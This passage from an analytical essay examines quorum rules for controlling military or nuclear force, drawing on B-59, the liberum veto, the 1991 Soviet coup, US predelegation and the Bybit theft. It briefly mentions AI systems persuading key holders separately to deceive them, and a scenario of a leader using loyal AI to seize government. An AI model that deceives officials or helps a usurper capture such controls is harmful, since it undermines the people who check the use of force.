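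Real holders would probably do worse at short deadlines than the table shows. The exponential distribution gives some probability to a response within ten seconds, but nobody can wake up, prove his identity and read an order that fast. An enemy who jams the network would also delay all the holders together, so their delays would not be independent.

### The argument from emergency

These delays are part of an argument for a low threshold:

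1. A state must answer some attacks within minutes.
2. A quorum may be out of reach during those minutes.
3. Failing to answer would do more harm than misuse of the force.
4. Therefore very few people, perhaps only one, should have to approve.

Whether a state must respond to an attack within minutes depends partly on what the attack can destroy. *Playing for Time on the Edge of the Apocalypse* (Ford, 2010) cites estimates that the United States could launch about 90% of its Minuteman missiles within three minutes of an authenticated order late in the Cold War. Those missiles sat in fixed silos, where an attack might destroy them before they could be used. But both superpowers also spent many billions of dollars on forces that could survive an attack and respond later, such as missile submarines. A state with enough of these forces has less need to respond within minutes.

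Hurrying is also dangerous. Ford lists false readings from American warning systems in 1961, 1962, 1979 and 1980, and a Russian alert in 1995 over a research rocket launched from Norway. Some campaigners therefore want states to "de-alert" their weapons, so that launching them would take hours, days or months of preparation. Ford thinks the debate should focus on how much time leaders have to decide. A state can keep the option of a quick launch without making it a policy. He would reduce the temptation to launch quickly by improving missile defences and making command systems harder to destroy.

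Winnefeld, a retired admiral who once commanded NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air defence command, proposes an option he calls "decide under attack". The president could order a response that submarines, bombers and any surviving land-based missiles would carry out a few hours later. He would cancel the order if the warning turned out to be false, but the response would go ahead if the attack was real and killed him. The president could still order an immediate launch if he was certain of the attack.

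Winnefeld acknowledges that the president might order the delayed response after a false warning, and that nobody could cancel it if the command system then failed, or if he were incapacitated with no successor at hand. He considers the odds minuscule because several unlikely events would have to coincide. But they would be more likely to coincide if they had a common cause. Winnefeld himself says that a cyber attack might produce a false warning. The same attack might also cut the links needed to cancel the response.

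Winnefeld is writing about a single decision-maker, but a delay would help a quorum even more. In the table, extending the deadline from 15 minutes to an hour raises a 5-of-5 quorum's chance of success from 28% to 99%. The benefit is harder to get with ground units, because a country that waits hours to resist an invasion may lose territory that it then has to retake. Nuclear retaliation can deter an enemy even if it would come hours later. A fast answer therefore matters more for the hypothetical country's army than for a well-protected nuclear arsenal.

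A quorum may be out of reach, but so may a single ruler. Winnefeld warns that if a president dies before acting, getting a usable decision from a successor will be very difficult. In the example, one named holder answers within 15 minutes 78% of the time, compared with 92% for a 3-of-5 quorum. The risk that people can't be reached is therefore a reason to have several who can act rather than rely on one.

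States can also make their key holders easier to reach. An officer carrying the launch briefcase follows the American president, who can then order a launch from anywhere, and a state could provide similar support to five officials. If this reduced their average delay from 10 minutes to 2, even 5-of-5 would meet the 15-minute deadline 99.7% of the time, as long as all five were alive and willing. In NATO, Lewis and Tertrais explain, collective nuclear use requires a consensus of all the members of the alliance's council, but the United States, Britain and France can each use their own weapons without one. A single reluctant ally can therefore block a collective response but cannot stop those three countries from acting on their own.

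The comparison of harms is the weakest premise. Even if one failed defence would be worse than one coup, W also depends on how often each kind of order arises. The argument also assumes that declarations of emergency are honest, but someone attempting a coup will declare an emergency too. If a declaration is enough to reduce the threshold from four approvals to one, a head of government who has lost an election can invent an uprising and use force with a single approval.

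The earlier formula can show how much a deadline should affect the threshold. Suppose W = 1, each of the five holders has a 5% chance of approving an illegitimate order, and all of them would eventually approve a legitimate one. With a 15-minute deadline, the best threshold is 2, which has a blocking risk of 1.0% and a capture risk of 2.3%. Raising the threshold to 3 cuts the capture risk to 0.1% but increases the blocking risk to 7.7%. A threshold of 1 is much worse than either, with a capture risk of 23%. So time pressure can justify a lower threshold, but in this example it doesn't justify letting one person act alone.

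Even this modest reduction depends on the holders still judging well when rushed. If they have no time to check what they are told, and their chance of approving an illegitimate order doubles to 10%, the best threshold returns to 3, though only narrowly. It therefore matters how easily holders can verify an emergency themselves. Many people can see armoured columns crossing a border, but a secret report of a plot may come from the plotter. A designer could also make the threshold fall over time.

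### What happened on B-59

The Soviet submarine B-59 is the best-known case in which a refusal may have prevented a disaster. There is good evidence that its captain, Savitsky, came dangerously close to using the nuclear torpedo, but much weaker evidence for the three-officer rule and Arkhipov's veto as Anderson reports them.

The story became public mainly through Vadim Orlov, who led a radio intelligence team on board. *Recollections of Vadim Orlov*, published by the National Security Archive, describes explosions next to the hull, temperatures above 45°C and officers fainting in the bad air. In his account, Savitsky could not contact the General Staff, shouted that the war might already have started and ordered an officer to prepare the nuclear torpedo. He then consulted Arkhipov and the deputy political officer, Ivan Maslennikov, and decided to surface. Orlov names the three men who supposedly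 had to agree, but he describes a conversation between them rather than a vote.

Arkhipov gave a different emphasis in a 1997 talk in Moscow (*Vice Admiral Vasili Arkhipov on Soviet Submarine Operations During the Cuban Missile Crisis*). He said the danger came after the submarine surfaced, when American aircraft flew just above it, fired their guns and switched on searchlights. A commander could instinctively have dived, he said, and once the submarine was under water, nobody would have asked whether the aircraft had been aiming at it. But the lights blinded the captain, and by the time he could see again, it was clear that the shots were passing alongside.

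Arkhipov mentioned neither a vote nor his own role. This doesn't prove there was no vote, because he was defending the navy. He accused the newspaper that first reported the incident of trying to defame Soviet commanders. The National Security Archive (2022) points out that he never used the word "nuclear" except when quoting the newspaper's headline.

Later recollections also put the crisis on the surface. Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another submarine in the same brigade, said in 2012 that Savitsky called for an urgent dive and for the nuclear torpedo, but a signals officer and his equipment blocked the stairway. By Ketov's account, Arkhipov, who was still on the tower, saw that the Americans were signalling, not attacking, and called Savitsky back. Plokhy tells much the same story in *The world's narrow escape from nuclear war*, with a searchlight stuck in the hatch and an American apology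 for the aircraft's behaviour. He attributes the escape to "dumb luck".

These accounts conflict on how far the crew got in carrying out the order. Ketov said it never reached the officer in charge of the torpedo. Arms Control Wonk's *Another Book on the Cuban Missile Crisis*, a review of Plokhy's longer history, says Savitsky ordered the torpedo doors closed again, which suggests the crew had already begun to carry out the earlier order. The National Security Archive notes that neither Orlov nor the later witnesses saw the exchange on the tower. Arkhipov did, but he died without describing it fully, and many Russian records are still secret.

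The rule itself is even less clear. Drent (2003), in *Confrontation in the Sargasso Sea*, compared two books based on the memories of Soviet submariners. According to one, only a special order from the defence minister could release the nuclear torpedoes. The other contains an imagined briefing in which commanders may fire them if attacked, but its description of one commander's written instructions matches the stricter rule.

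Other accounts give the officers on board a say. Arms Control Wonk (2010) claimed that the three had promised each other that they would vote if they lost contact with their superiors, and fire only if all agreed. The National Interest's *Exposed* says that firing normally required two officers to agree, and that Arkhipov had a say because he happened to be on board. The later Arms Control Wonk review repeats the story of the pact but adds that Plokhy does not confirm the vote. The quorum on B-59 may therefore have been three of three, or two of two with Arkhipov added, or there may have been no lawful quorum on board.

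The B-59 incident is good evidence for having a second senior officer nearby who can question a frightened commander. It shows little about how well a formal quorum works, because Arkhipov was the brigade's chief of staff and Savitsky had reason to listen to him regardless of the rule. If the hatch had been clear, Savitsky might have given his orders below before Arkhipov could correct him.

If the submarines needed the defence minister's order to fire, they also risked being unable to fire in a real emergency. Drent reports that Moscow broadcast to them on an inflexible schedule, and that another submarine, B-36, needed 48 attempts to send one radio report. In a real war, a legitimate order to fire might have reached them far too late.

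### The liberum veto

The Sejm, the parliament of the Polish-Lithuanian Commonwealth, provides a much longer record of what happens when one person can block a decision. Under the liberum veto, or "free veto", a single deputy could end a session. From the middle of the seventeenth century, his objection also cancelled everything the session had already passed, because the Sejm treated a session's laws as a single whole. The Sejm's control over force was indirect, since the army depended on the taxes it approved.

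Unanimity had worked better before then. Choińska-Mika explains in *Liberum veto i polski parlamentaryzm* that the Sejm sought everyone's agreement by weighing opinions instead of counting votes, and that protests encouraged members to look for a compromise. In 1611, objections struck down some resolutions while others passed.

The turning point is usually dated to March 1652, when the deputy Władysław Siciński protested against extending the Sejm's session and left. Popular accounts call this the first use of the veto to break up a Sejm, but he objected only to continuing past the legal time limit. Kalinowska (2025) still concludes that the events of that month seriously changed the approach to parliamentary procedure and laid the basis for the veto's later destabilising use.

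The encyclopaedia article *Liberum veto* counts about 150 Sejms between 1573 and 1763, of which 53 passed no legislation. The veto is usually blamed for 32 of those failures, or about one Sejm in five. The failures were concentrated in the first half of the eighteenth century. In the thirty-year reign of Augustus III, which ended in 1763, only one Sejm passed any laws.

Very few deputies had to misuse the veto to cause this much damage. The eighteenth-century Sejm had about 200 deputies. If each had independently had a 1 in 800 chance of ending a session, about one Sejm in five would have been stopped. The real deputies were not independent, since many served powerful patrons, but the calculation shows that a large group bound by a unanimity rule can fail often even when each member is very unlikely to block it.

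Russia, Prussia and other powers made use of the veto less rare by bribing Polish deputies to break up sessions that threatened their interests, and rival Polish magnates did the same. Because enlarging the army required every deputy's consent, a foreign envoy could stop it by winning over just one. In 1764 Russia and Prussia agreed by treaty to preserve the Polish constitution, including the veto. These neighbours stood to gain from a weak Poland and understood the value of a blocking coalition of one. Each permanent member of the UN Security Council has the same power over the Council's resolutions.

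Czapliński identified the unanimity rule as one of the main causes of the Sejm's difficulties, but asked whether the nobles had serious reasons for it or were merely inexperienced and narrow-minded. The historian Zofia Zielińska, writing in Teologia Polityczna, describes their obsessive fear that the king would win over a majority and destroy their liberty. They preferred a broken Sejm to that risk, because the lone objector might be the only defender of liberty whom nobody had bribed.

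This was a reasonable argument about capture, since a king would have had to win over everyone. But it overlooked that the objector might be the one who had taken the bribe. The nobles could have kept most of their protection with much less risk of obstruction. If a measure had needed the support of 180 out of 200 deputies, the king would still have had to win over nearly all of them, but a foreign envoy would have had to bribe 21 deputies to block it instead of one.

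## When a small coalition gains control of the quorum

The Polish nobles feared that a king would win over the people meant to restrain him. A usurper can likewise win over the key holders. Whether a higher threshold would stop him depends largely on how he obtains their approvals.

### How plotters get approvals

A higher threshold makes it harder to gain control by bribing or coercing key holders. Plotters can offer money, promotion or a promise of immunity, but they need k people to accept, and anyone they approach might expose them. If each official has an independent 20% chance of reporting the offer, the chance that at least one reports it is 49% with three officials and 67% with five. Plotters who threaten officials' families face a similar risk, because they must frighten k officials before any of them can raise the alarm.

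A thief can steal one share this year and another next year. Brandão and colleagues describe a defence called proactive secret sharing. The holders periodically receive new shares of the same key and erase the old ones. Old shares don't work with new ones, so a thief has to steal k shares within one period. A higher threshold again helps, unless one organisation stores several of the shares, as happened before the 2022 theft from Ronin, a cryptocurrency network.

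A deceived holder approves willingly but is wrong about what he is approving. He may believe a forged report of an uprising, or his screen may show a harmless order while he signs a different one. Forging a report for five people takes little more effort than forging it for three, and AI systems that argue with each holder separately might make deceit even easier. A higher threshold helps only if the additional holders are likely to detect the deception.

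Someone who can appoint and dismiss key holders may not have to corrupt anyone. A head of government with this power can keep replacing officials who refuse with more obliging ones until he has k approvals. If he can replace all seven officials in the hypothetical country, the quorum is really one-of-one. He may never have to dismiss anybody, because officials who want to keep their jobs know he can replace them.

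A designer can slow a leader who tries to capture the quorum by replacing key holders. Officials can have fixed terms, or a new holder's key can be unusable for its first six months. The threshold should also be a fixed number. If the rule is "a majority of the holders in office", dismissing four of the seven and leaving their posts empty cuts the threshold from four to two. If the threshold stays at four, the three remaining holders can't unlock the force. That is a blocking failure, but it keeps the units from the usurper. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a study of how a small group might use AI to seize power, warns that a powerful leader could remove many safeguards in the process. Rules about dismissal therefore give little protection if the leader can repeal them alone.

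### One event that captures everyone

The capture risks in the five-holder example assumed that holders fail independently. Suppose there is also a 1% chance that one event, such as a convincing forgery or a purge, makes all five approve an illegitimate order. At k = 3, the capture risk is then

0.01 + 0.99 × 0.00116 = 1.11%

At k = 5, it is

0.01 + 0.99 × 0.0000003 = 1.00%

Moving from 3-of-5 to 5-of-5 now reduces the capture risk only from about 1.1% to 1.0%, while the blocking risk still rises from 0.9% to 41%. The designer could get the same reduction at k = 3 by lowering the chance of the shared event from 1% to 0.89%. Halving that chance would bring the capture risk down to 0.6%. Separating the holders so that fewer events can affect all of them can therefore reduce the capture risk far more than raising k does, and it need not make blocking more likely.

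The shared event also has almost no effect on the best threshold, because it adds the same 1% to the capture risk at every k. With W = 1, the best threshold is still 3. Requiring more approvals doesn't protect against an event that captures every holder, but it does help against one that captures only some of them. If three of the five holders are ministers who obey the same party leader, raising k from 3 to 4 means that the leader also needs the approval of one of the other two holders.

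Approvals are also weaker evidence of a legitimate order when holders can fail together. With independent holders, five approvals out of five favour a legitimate order by 18⁵, or about 1.9 million, to 1. With the shared event, they favour it by only 59 to 1, because a captured group would also approve unanimously. Three approvals and two refusals favour it by 65 to 1, slightly more than unanimity does, since the refusals show that nobody has captured the whole group. But a designer can't make the rule favour split votes, because plotters who controlled all five holders would tell one of them to refuse.

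Very small estimates of capture risk are suspect for the same reason. Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, reports that Soviet designers studied how many people should take part in a launch decision, and wanted an unauthorised launch to be about as unlikely as a catastrophic collision with a large asteroid. Multiplying the chances of several independent failures can produce a number that small, but even a one-in-a-thousand chance of a conspiracy among the key holders would make that number irrelevant.

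### The effective number of holders

With the shared event included, each of the five holders approves 5.95% of illegitimate orders. Two independent holders with the same approval rate would both approve only 0.35% of them. The 5-of-5 quorum has a capture risk of 1.0%, so it gives less protection than two independent holders who must both agree.

One way to measure this is to ask how many independent holders, under a rule of unanimity, would have the same capture risk. If R is the capture risk and c is the chance that one holder approves an illegitimate order, this effective number is

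m = ln R / ln c

For 5-of-5 with the shared event, the effective number of holders, m, is 1.6 instead of 5. Requiring a hundred holders to agree would still give an m of 1.6, because R cannot fall below the 1% chance of the shared event. Reducing that chance to 0.1% would raise m to 2.3.

Survey statisticians use a different formula for correlated answers, n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ), where ρ is the correlation between any two answers. For the five holders, it gives an effective number of about 3. But the formula is meant for averages, and a quorum's designer cares about the rare case in which everyone fails at once. Using the formula here would make the group look safer than it is.

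The shared event raises each official's chance of approving an illegitimate order only from 5% to 5.95%, so examining the officials separately would not reveal the problem. Designers have to look for what the officials have in common, such as an employer, a source of intelligence, a device manufacturer or a bodyguard service. No person, party or system should control enough holders to capture or block the force alone. With seven holders and k = 4, that means controlling no more than three.

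Two appointing bodies are never enough to prevent either one from capturing or blocking the force alone. If control requires k of the n holders, each body may appoint at most k − 1 holders to prevent capture and at most n − k to prevent blocking. These two limits add up to n − 1, so the lower one is less than half of n. But one of the two bodies must appoint at least half of the holders. The designer therefore needs at least three bodies, and likewise at least three companies to supply the devices.

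### Which institutions could hold the keys

The table applies this test to some groups that might hold the keys to the ground units. Appointment rules vary between countries, so the entries describe only typical arrangements.

| Key holders | Who chooses or removes them | What could compromise them together |
|---|---|---|
| Ministers of one cabinet | The head of government, often at will | His orders, a shared fear of losing office, the same briefings |
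| Officials of different branches | Voters, parliament and the executive, by separate procedures | One party that wins control of every branch |
| Leaders of opposition parties | Their own members and voters | A ban on their parties, mass arrests, a common funder |
| Judges of the highest court | Often the executive and parliament together, for long terms | New laws on retirement or the size of the court, threats |
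| Allied states | Their own voters or rulers | Dependence on one powerful ally, shared false intelligence |

Ministers from one cabinet are the weakest choice of holders, because five of them may amount to little more than one if the prime minister can quickly replace them all. Officials from different branches seem much more independent, but in a parliamentary system the party that chooses the prime minister usually also chooses the presiding officer of at least one chamber.

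Opposition leaders have the best reason to refuse to approve an order to surround parliament, because they might be the targets. They may also have a reason to withhold approval in a real emergency, if they expect voters to blame the government for a defeat. Judges with long terms have less to gain either way, but they may know little about military matters and can still give in to pressure. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a head of state pressures the judiciary into letting him automate much of the government with loyal AI.

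A domestic usurper cannot dismiss or arrest an allied government that holds keys. But an ally may have its own reasons to leave the country undefended, or may prefer the usurper. Given Poland's experience with its neighbours, it would be unwise to give foreign states enough keys to block the force on their own.

The seven officials in the hypothetical country do badly on this test. The head of government probably appoints the defence minister and the chief of the general staff. If his party also controls both chambers, it holds five of the seven keys and can capture the force on its own at k = 4. Raising k to 6 would require it to win over one of the two judges, but any two key holders could then prevent the force from being used.

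Changing who holds the keys works better. Suppose the leaders of the two largest opposition parties replace the chief of the general staff and one of the presiding officers. The governing party then has three keys, the opposition two and the court two. At k = 4, none of the three groups can capture or block the force alone. The chief of the general staff can still advise the keyholders without a key.

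### The Soviet briefcases in August 1991

In August 1991, opponents of Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms tried to seize power in the Soviet Union. They confined him to his holiday residence at Foros in Crimea, announced that he was ill and named his vice-president, Gennady Yanaev, acting president. The plotters included the defence minister, Dmitri Yazov, and the head of the KGB, Vladimir Kryuchkov. Gorbachev, Yazov and the chief of the General Staff, Mikhail Moiseyev, each had a "nuclear briefcase", a portable terminal for authorising the use of nuclear weapons.

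Podvig explains that a briefcase transmitted a preliminary command, which made it physically possible to send a launch order through the communication system. It could not fire a missile. The launch order would normally come later, once nuclear explosions on Soviet territory had confirmed an attack. The General Staff held the codes that unlocked the weapons. The Moscow Times' *Whose Nuclear Button?* compares the difference between authorising and enabling a launch to that between owning something and possessing it.

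*Adventures of the "Nuclear Briefcase"* (Tsypkin, 2004) includes translated testimony from the officers who looked after Gorbachev's terminal. At 16:32 on 18 August they lost contact with both him and Moscow because the KGB, which ran the lines, had cut them. General Valentin Varennikov, one of the plotters, told the officer on duty that the lines would stay down for 24 hours and that the president knew about it. The General Staff officer responsible for the terminal heard that a rock slide had damaged the cable. The next day, on orders from the General Staff, the officers flew to Moscow with the terminal, whose memory had been erased.

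Sources disagree about who could have launched nuclear weapons while Gorbachev was cut off. The officer responsible for the terminal said the system was useless without it. Gennady Pavlov, a Soviet expert on nuclear targeting, told US senators that the president, defence minister and chief of the General Staff all had to authorise a launch, except in response to a nuclear attack (Los Angeles Times, *Soviet ICBMs Called Secure During Coup*, 1991). If this was a three-of-three quorum, the plotters had blocked most uses of the arsenal without gaining control of it.

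Blair took the opposite view in *The Plight of the Russian Military and Nuclear Control*, a paper for an American commission on missile threats. He wrote that Yazov and Moiseyev held the power to launch for three days, and that the General Staff could use its codes with or without the politicians' permission. The Russian prosecutor who investigated the plotters also concluded that army and KGB generals had been in control.

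These accounts are easier to reconcile if the three briefcases were the official route to a launch and the General Staff could bypass it. Podvig warns there is no reliable information about exactly who had to take part, though he is almost certain the Soviet leader could not order a launch alone. When Senator Sam Nunn asked Gorbachev in September whether he had kept control throughout the coup, Gorbachev said "absolutely". According to the National Security Archive (2021), Nunn was not reassured.

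The plotters also tried to replace Gorbachev with Yanaev as a key holder. Under the succession rules, Yanaev should have received a backup briefcase, but only the military could activate it, and Tsypkin found no evidence that it did. He thinks the officers in charge were in no hurry to help a visibly shaky acting president who might soon lose.

Blair told the senators that the commanders of the rocket forces, the navy and the air force had agreed to disobey any launch order from the plotters. He found it "unsettling" that so much depended on the opposition of individual commanders. Tsypkin reports that operators in Moscow also deactivated the other two briefcases. Moiseyev claimed credit, telling an Italian newspaper that he had changed the codes and made all three briefcases useless.

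Some of these claims came from people with reputations to protect. *The Russian Military's Role in Politics* (1995) notes that many military leaders tried to distance themselves from the coup after it failed. Tsypkin counts Moiseyev among its supporters, but a correction in the Los Angeles Times (1991) said that nobody had established this, and Gorbachev denied it. The agreement between the three commanders is better supported, because Blair and Tsypkin both report it. No launch order came, so nobody knows whether the commanders would have kept to it.

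The three holders were not independent, whatever the formal rule was. The chief of the General Staff served under the defence minister, and the KGB controlled the president's guards and telephones. Time reported in 1992 that there were three devices, two of which had to work together. It said the Defence Ministry held two, one of them a spare that could replace either of the others, including President Yeltsin's. If that was accurate, a two-of-three quorum gave one ministry enough devices to act without the president.

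The plotters' use of conventional forces is closer to the case of the ground units. In *Russian Supreme Soviet Investigation of the 1991 Coup* (1996), a translation of parliamentary hearings, Yevgeny Shaposhnikov, then head of the air force, said that Yazov ordered the armed forces to a higher state of readiness at a 6 a.m. meeting. Almost everyone who received the directive carried out at least the parts about alertness and guard duty. The army brought about 5,000 troops and more than 350 tanks into Moscow, but the commander in Leningrad coordinated with the mayor and refused to send troops into the city. Shaposhnikov told Yazov that the army was doing something wrong. He believed that Yazov had never decided to use the army against the people.

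Shaposhnikov became defence minister after the coup and removed 30 senior commanders and officials. He also announced that any troop movement would need the approval of parliament and the president, as well as the signatures of the commander in chief and the chief of the General Staff. The two signatures make it clear who is responsible, but both officers belong to the same chain of command, so parliament's approval is a more independent check.

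Yeltsin split up the KGB, and by 2004 the president's bodyguards and communications belonged to a service that answered only to the president. Tsypkin thought it would not be easy to cut off President Putin's telephones. Although such an arrangement protects a president against plotters, it does not protect the country if the president is the one plotting.

### The Bybit theft

On 21 February 2025, the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit tried to make a routine transfer from a wallet that had a three-of-six quorum, according to Curvegrid's *The ByBit Safe{Wallet} Hack* (2025). Three signers gave valid approvals, but the transaction they were shown was not the one they signed, which gave thieves control of the wallet. The thieves took about $1.46 billion, almost everything in it. The total of six signers comes from Curvegrid, a software company, but Rivas, Santos and Sanz confirm in *In-Depth Technical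 Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (2025) that at least three people had to sign, and they put the loss at more than $1.4 billion. The FBI blamed hackers working for North Korea.

Bybit's signers all relied on one outside company's platform to show them what they were signing, which gave them a common cause of failure. Trail of Bits' *How Threat Modeling Could Have Prevented the $1.5B Bybit Hack* (2025), published four days after the theft, blamed the signers' own devices, but Rivas and colleagues and the Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist* trace the theft to the platform. Trail of Bits also describes similar thefts of $230 million from WazirX and $50 million from Radiant Capital. In each case, the attackers exploited people and procedures, not flaws in the code.

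Nobody had to bribe a signer or break the cryptography. A higher threshold would have helped only if one of the additional signers had checked the transaction some other way. According to an account in Communications of the ACM, the signers could have verified the full details on their separate hardware devices but did not.

Suppose each signer independently has a 10% chance of making such a check, and anyone who finds a discrepancy warns the others. The chance that nobody checks is 73% with three signers and 53% with six. With three signers who each check half the time, it is 12.5%. In this example, persuading the existing signers to check more often is much more effective than doubling their number, and it does not let any more people block a payment. If a government used the same approach for the ground units, some key holders would read each order on equipment from a different maker and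 hear about the emergency from a different intelligence service.

### Whether more holders always help

Requiring a majority of a larger group reduces both risks when holders are independent, but every new holder is another target and another possible source of leaks. One might let malware into a network that all the holders use, or tell plotters how the officials verify orders. Brandão and colleagues warn that when a scheme tolerates only a few compromised shares, splitting a key can make an attack easier than if the key were whole.

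Suppose each holder adds an independent 0.2% chance of a leak that lets plotters capture all the holders. The other probabilities are the same as in the five-holder example.

| Quorum | Capture risk without leaks | Capture risk with leaks | Blocking risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-of-5 | 0.12% | 1.1% | 0.86% |
| 4-of-7 | 0.02% | 1.4% | 0.27% |
| 5-of-9 | 0.003% | 1.8% | 0.09% |

Adding holders still makes blocking less likely, but it now makes capture more likely. If W = 1, the two risks add up to 2.0% with five holders, 1.7% with seven and 1.9% with nine, so seven is best in this example. The 0.2% is only an illustration, but any risk that grows with each new holder will eventually outweigh the shrinking benefit of adding more.

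Removing a holder can even make capture harder. Suppose the head of government controls three of seven keys, including the one held by the chief of the general staff. At k = 4, he needs one more approval. If the chief loses his key and k stays at 4, the head of government needs two more. However, this leaves fewer holders available in an emergency. If each has a 10% chance of missing a legitimate order, the risk that the order is blocked rises from 0.27% to 1.6%. Giving the chief's key to somebody independent avoids this increase, if the designer can find such a person.

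## How each kind of failure has led designers to weaken locks

A quorum may not stay as well balanced as it was designed to be. After a blocking failure, or a warning of one, the people in charge of a lock may decide it is too strict and loosen it. If they fear a capture failure, they may take authority away from people they distrust and give it to one person they trust. Either response can make the force easier to seize.

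A change weakens a lock if it allows a smaller or less independent group to unlock the force. The obvious way is to lower the threshold, but designers can also add an override, hand out spare or shared keys, choose a code that everybody knows, give approval in advance or give the authority to fewer people. A country could make all of these other changes and still have an official rule of 3-of-5.

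An override can matter far more than the rule it bypasses. In the five-holder example, the 3-of-5 quorum had a capture risk of 0.12%. Suppose the designers add an emergency route that a sixth official can use alone, and that he approves 5% of illegitimate orders. Plotters can try both routes, so the capture risk becomes

1 − (1 − 0.0012) × (1 − 0.05) = 5.1%

Almost all of the country's protection against capture now depends on the sixth official.

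### The president alone

American launch authority rests with one person partly because civilian leaders feared what the military might do with the bomb. A July 1945 order let the air force drop atomic bombs on Japan as they became ready, without further approval. On 10 August, the day after the Nagasaki bombing, President Truman required his express approval for any further use. In 1948 he refused to give the armed forces custody of the weapons. His defence secretary, James Forrestal, wrote in his diary that Truman did not want "some dashing lieutenant colonel" deciding when to use one.

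This protected the country against a general acting on his own. But nobody gained the power to stop the president, so a measure meant to prevent misuse produced a one-of-one quorum at the top. In *Q&A*, an interview with the nuclear-control scholar Bruce Blair, Jacobson (2018) wrote that no cabinet member could curb the president's authority to order a nuclear strike.

The president has to prove his identity before ordering a launch. According to War on the Rocks, an officer in the Pentagon's command centre reads out a series of letters, and the president gives the matching response from a laminated card. This stops an impostor but not a president who has lost his judgement, because he still has the card. Blair (2018), in *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority*, saw important virtues in the American procedure but called for major changes to restrain a president who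 tried to start a nuclear war without apparent cause, and to stop the procedure from rushing a president into retaliation.

Fear of the military explains only part of the arrangement, since one person can also decide faster than a committee. But one person is easier to kill or cut off, and Truman's successor, Eisenhower, had to decide what would happen if the president were killed or couldn't be reached.

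### Approval in advance

President Eisenhower feared that a Soviet attack might leave nobody able to order a response, so he gave some commanders authority to use nuclear weapons without asking him. According to the National Security Archive, he began in the mid-1950s with weapons for defending American airspace, and soon supported broader instructions. He signed an authorisation in May 1957 and approved detailed instructions in early 1959, subject to revision. The National Security Archive's *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998) dates this approval to late 1959, perhaps because it is referring to the revised version.

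The heads of the Strategic Air Command and of American forces in Europe and the Atlantic were among the commanders who could respond with nuclear weapons if an enemy attacked and they could not reach the president. Feaver and Geers report that up to seven senior commanders held launch authority at some point between the Eisenhower and Ford administrations.

In such an emergency, a one-of-one quorum became something like one-of-eight. An enemy could no longer prevent retaliation by killing the president, but any of the seven commanders might misuse his authority. If each of the eight people had an independent 1% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one would do so would be 7.7%.

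Eisenhower knew about this danger. He wrote parts of the instructions himself and told his defence secretary, Thomas Gates, to make sure every commander understood their letter and spirit. The President and the Bomb's *Authorization for the Expenditure of Nuclear Weapons* describes a 1957 draft that limited commanders to the necessary weapons and military targets and required them to report any use to the president immediately. The instructions in the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic* told the commander to warn his bomber crews that he might recall them before they reached their targets.

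None of these limits was a physical lock. Feaver and Geers explain that pre-delegation works only if a commander already has everything he needs to issue a valid order, so he can also make an unauthorised order look authorised to his subordinates. They quote General Curtis LeMay, then head of the Strategic Air Command, telling a presidential commission in 1957 that he would destroy Soviet bombers on the ground if he saw them massing for an attack. That would have been a first strike, but the pre-delegation instructions concerned a response.

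Advance approval also forces a leader to choose a response before he knows what has happened. Until 1968, a plan called Furtherance provided for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China if the president was dead or missing. A commander who followed it could have attacked a country that had nothing to do with the war. In October 1968, President Johnson's advisers recommended that the plan allow a response against only one of the two countries, and a non-nuclear response to a conventional attack.

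The United States reportedly planned to revoke at least some of these arrangements in 1976. But unnamed sources told the Los Angeles Times that some elements still existed in 1998 (*Ike Delegated Approval for Nuclear Strike, Files Show*). Feaver and Geers say the public does not know whether any remain.

### The Minuteman codes

The best-known and most disputed story about a weakened nuclear lock concerns Minuteman missiles, which the United States began to deploy in 1962. Crews in separate launch centres controlled the missiles, which were kept in underground silos. As with permissive action links, a code protects against a rogue crew only if the crew doesn't already know it.

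Blair (2004), in *Keeping Presidents in the Nuclear Dark*, described what he called the missing locks on these missiles. He later restated his claim that, before 1977, the missiles would accept the launch command only if crews set a panel in the launch centre to eight zeros before turning their keys, and that every crew knew the code. The reason usually given is that the military did not want a code to delay a launch.

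The Air Force denies this. In a document prepared for Congress, it said that a code of eight zeros "has never been used to enable or launch" a Minuteman missile. Blair (2015) quoted the denial and stood by his account.

Blair was a Minuteman launch officer from 1972 to 1974, so he knew the panel from experience in those years but must have relied on other evidence for the 1960s. He also spent much of his later career arguing for stricter nuclear controls. The Air Force has better access to its own records, but it had an obvious reason to deny an embarrassing story. The dispute might partly be about words, if the Air Force regards eight zeros as the panel's neutral setting and not as a code. Blair's claim is specific enough that launch checklists from the period could confirm or refute it.

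Popular versions go further than Blair did. Today I Found Out's *For Nearly Two Decades the Nuclear Launch Code at all Minuteman Silos* says the zeros lasted nearly twenty years, but only fifteen passed between the first deployments and 1977. Even if Blair was right, a lone intruder who knew the code could not have launched a missile, because the crew's two officers still had to turn their keys and the system had further safeguards against a single rogue crew. But the zeros would have removed the country's protection against crews who agreed to launch without an order.

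### A route around the veto

The United Nations created a different kind of override in 1950. Its Security Council then had eleven members, and a decision on the use of force needed seven votes and no veto from any of the five permanent members. That summer the Council recommended that states help South Korea resist an invasion from the North. It could do so only because the Soviet Union was boycotting its meetings. The Soviet delegate returned in August, and his veto blocked further decisions on the war.

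On 3 November the General Assembly, in which every member state has one vote, adopted the Uniting for Peace resolution. It lets the Assembly take up an apparent threat to the peace, breach of the peace or act of aggression when disagreement among the permanent members prevents the Council from dealing with it. The Assembly can then recommend collective measures, meeting in an emergency session if necessary. Any seven members of the Council could call such a session, and no permanent member could veto the call.

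The resolution lets the Assembly recommend armed force in response to a breach of the peace or an act of aggression, but mentions only other measures for a threat to the peace. The Assembly cannot order anyone to fight, whereas the Council can make decisions that bind every member state. In 1962 the International Court of Justice advised that only the Council could undertake coercive enforcement, though the Assembly could set up peacekeeping forces with the consent of the states concerned. Lawyers still disagree about whether an Assembly recommendation can make an otherwise illegal use of force legal.

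The new route made blocking much harder. Important decisions in the Assembly need two-thirds of the members present and voting. If all sixty members in 1950 voted, that meant forty votes, so blocking a recommendation took twenty-one states instead of one permanent member. This weakened the protection that the veto had given each permanent member against UN action. In February 1951 the Assembly found that China had committed aggression in Korea and called on states to continue helping the UN forces there.

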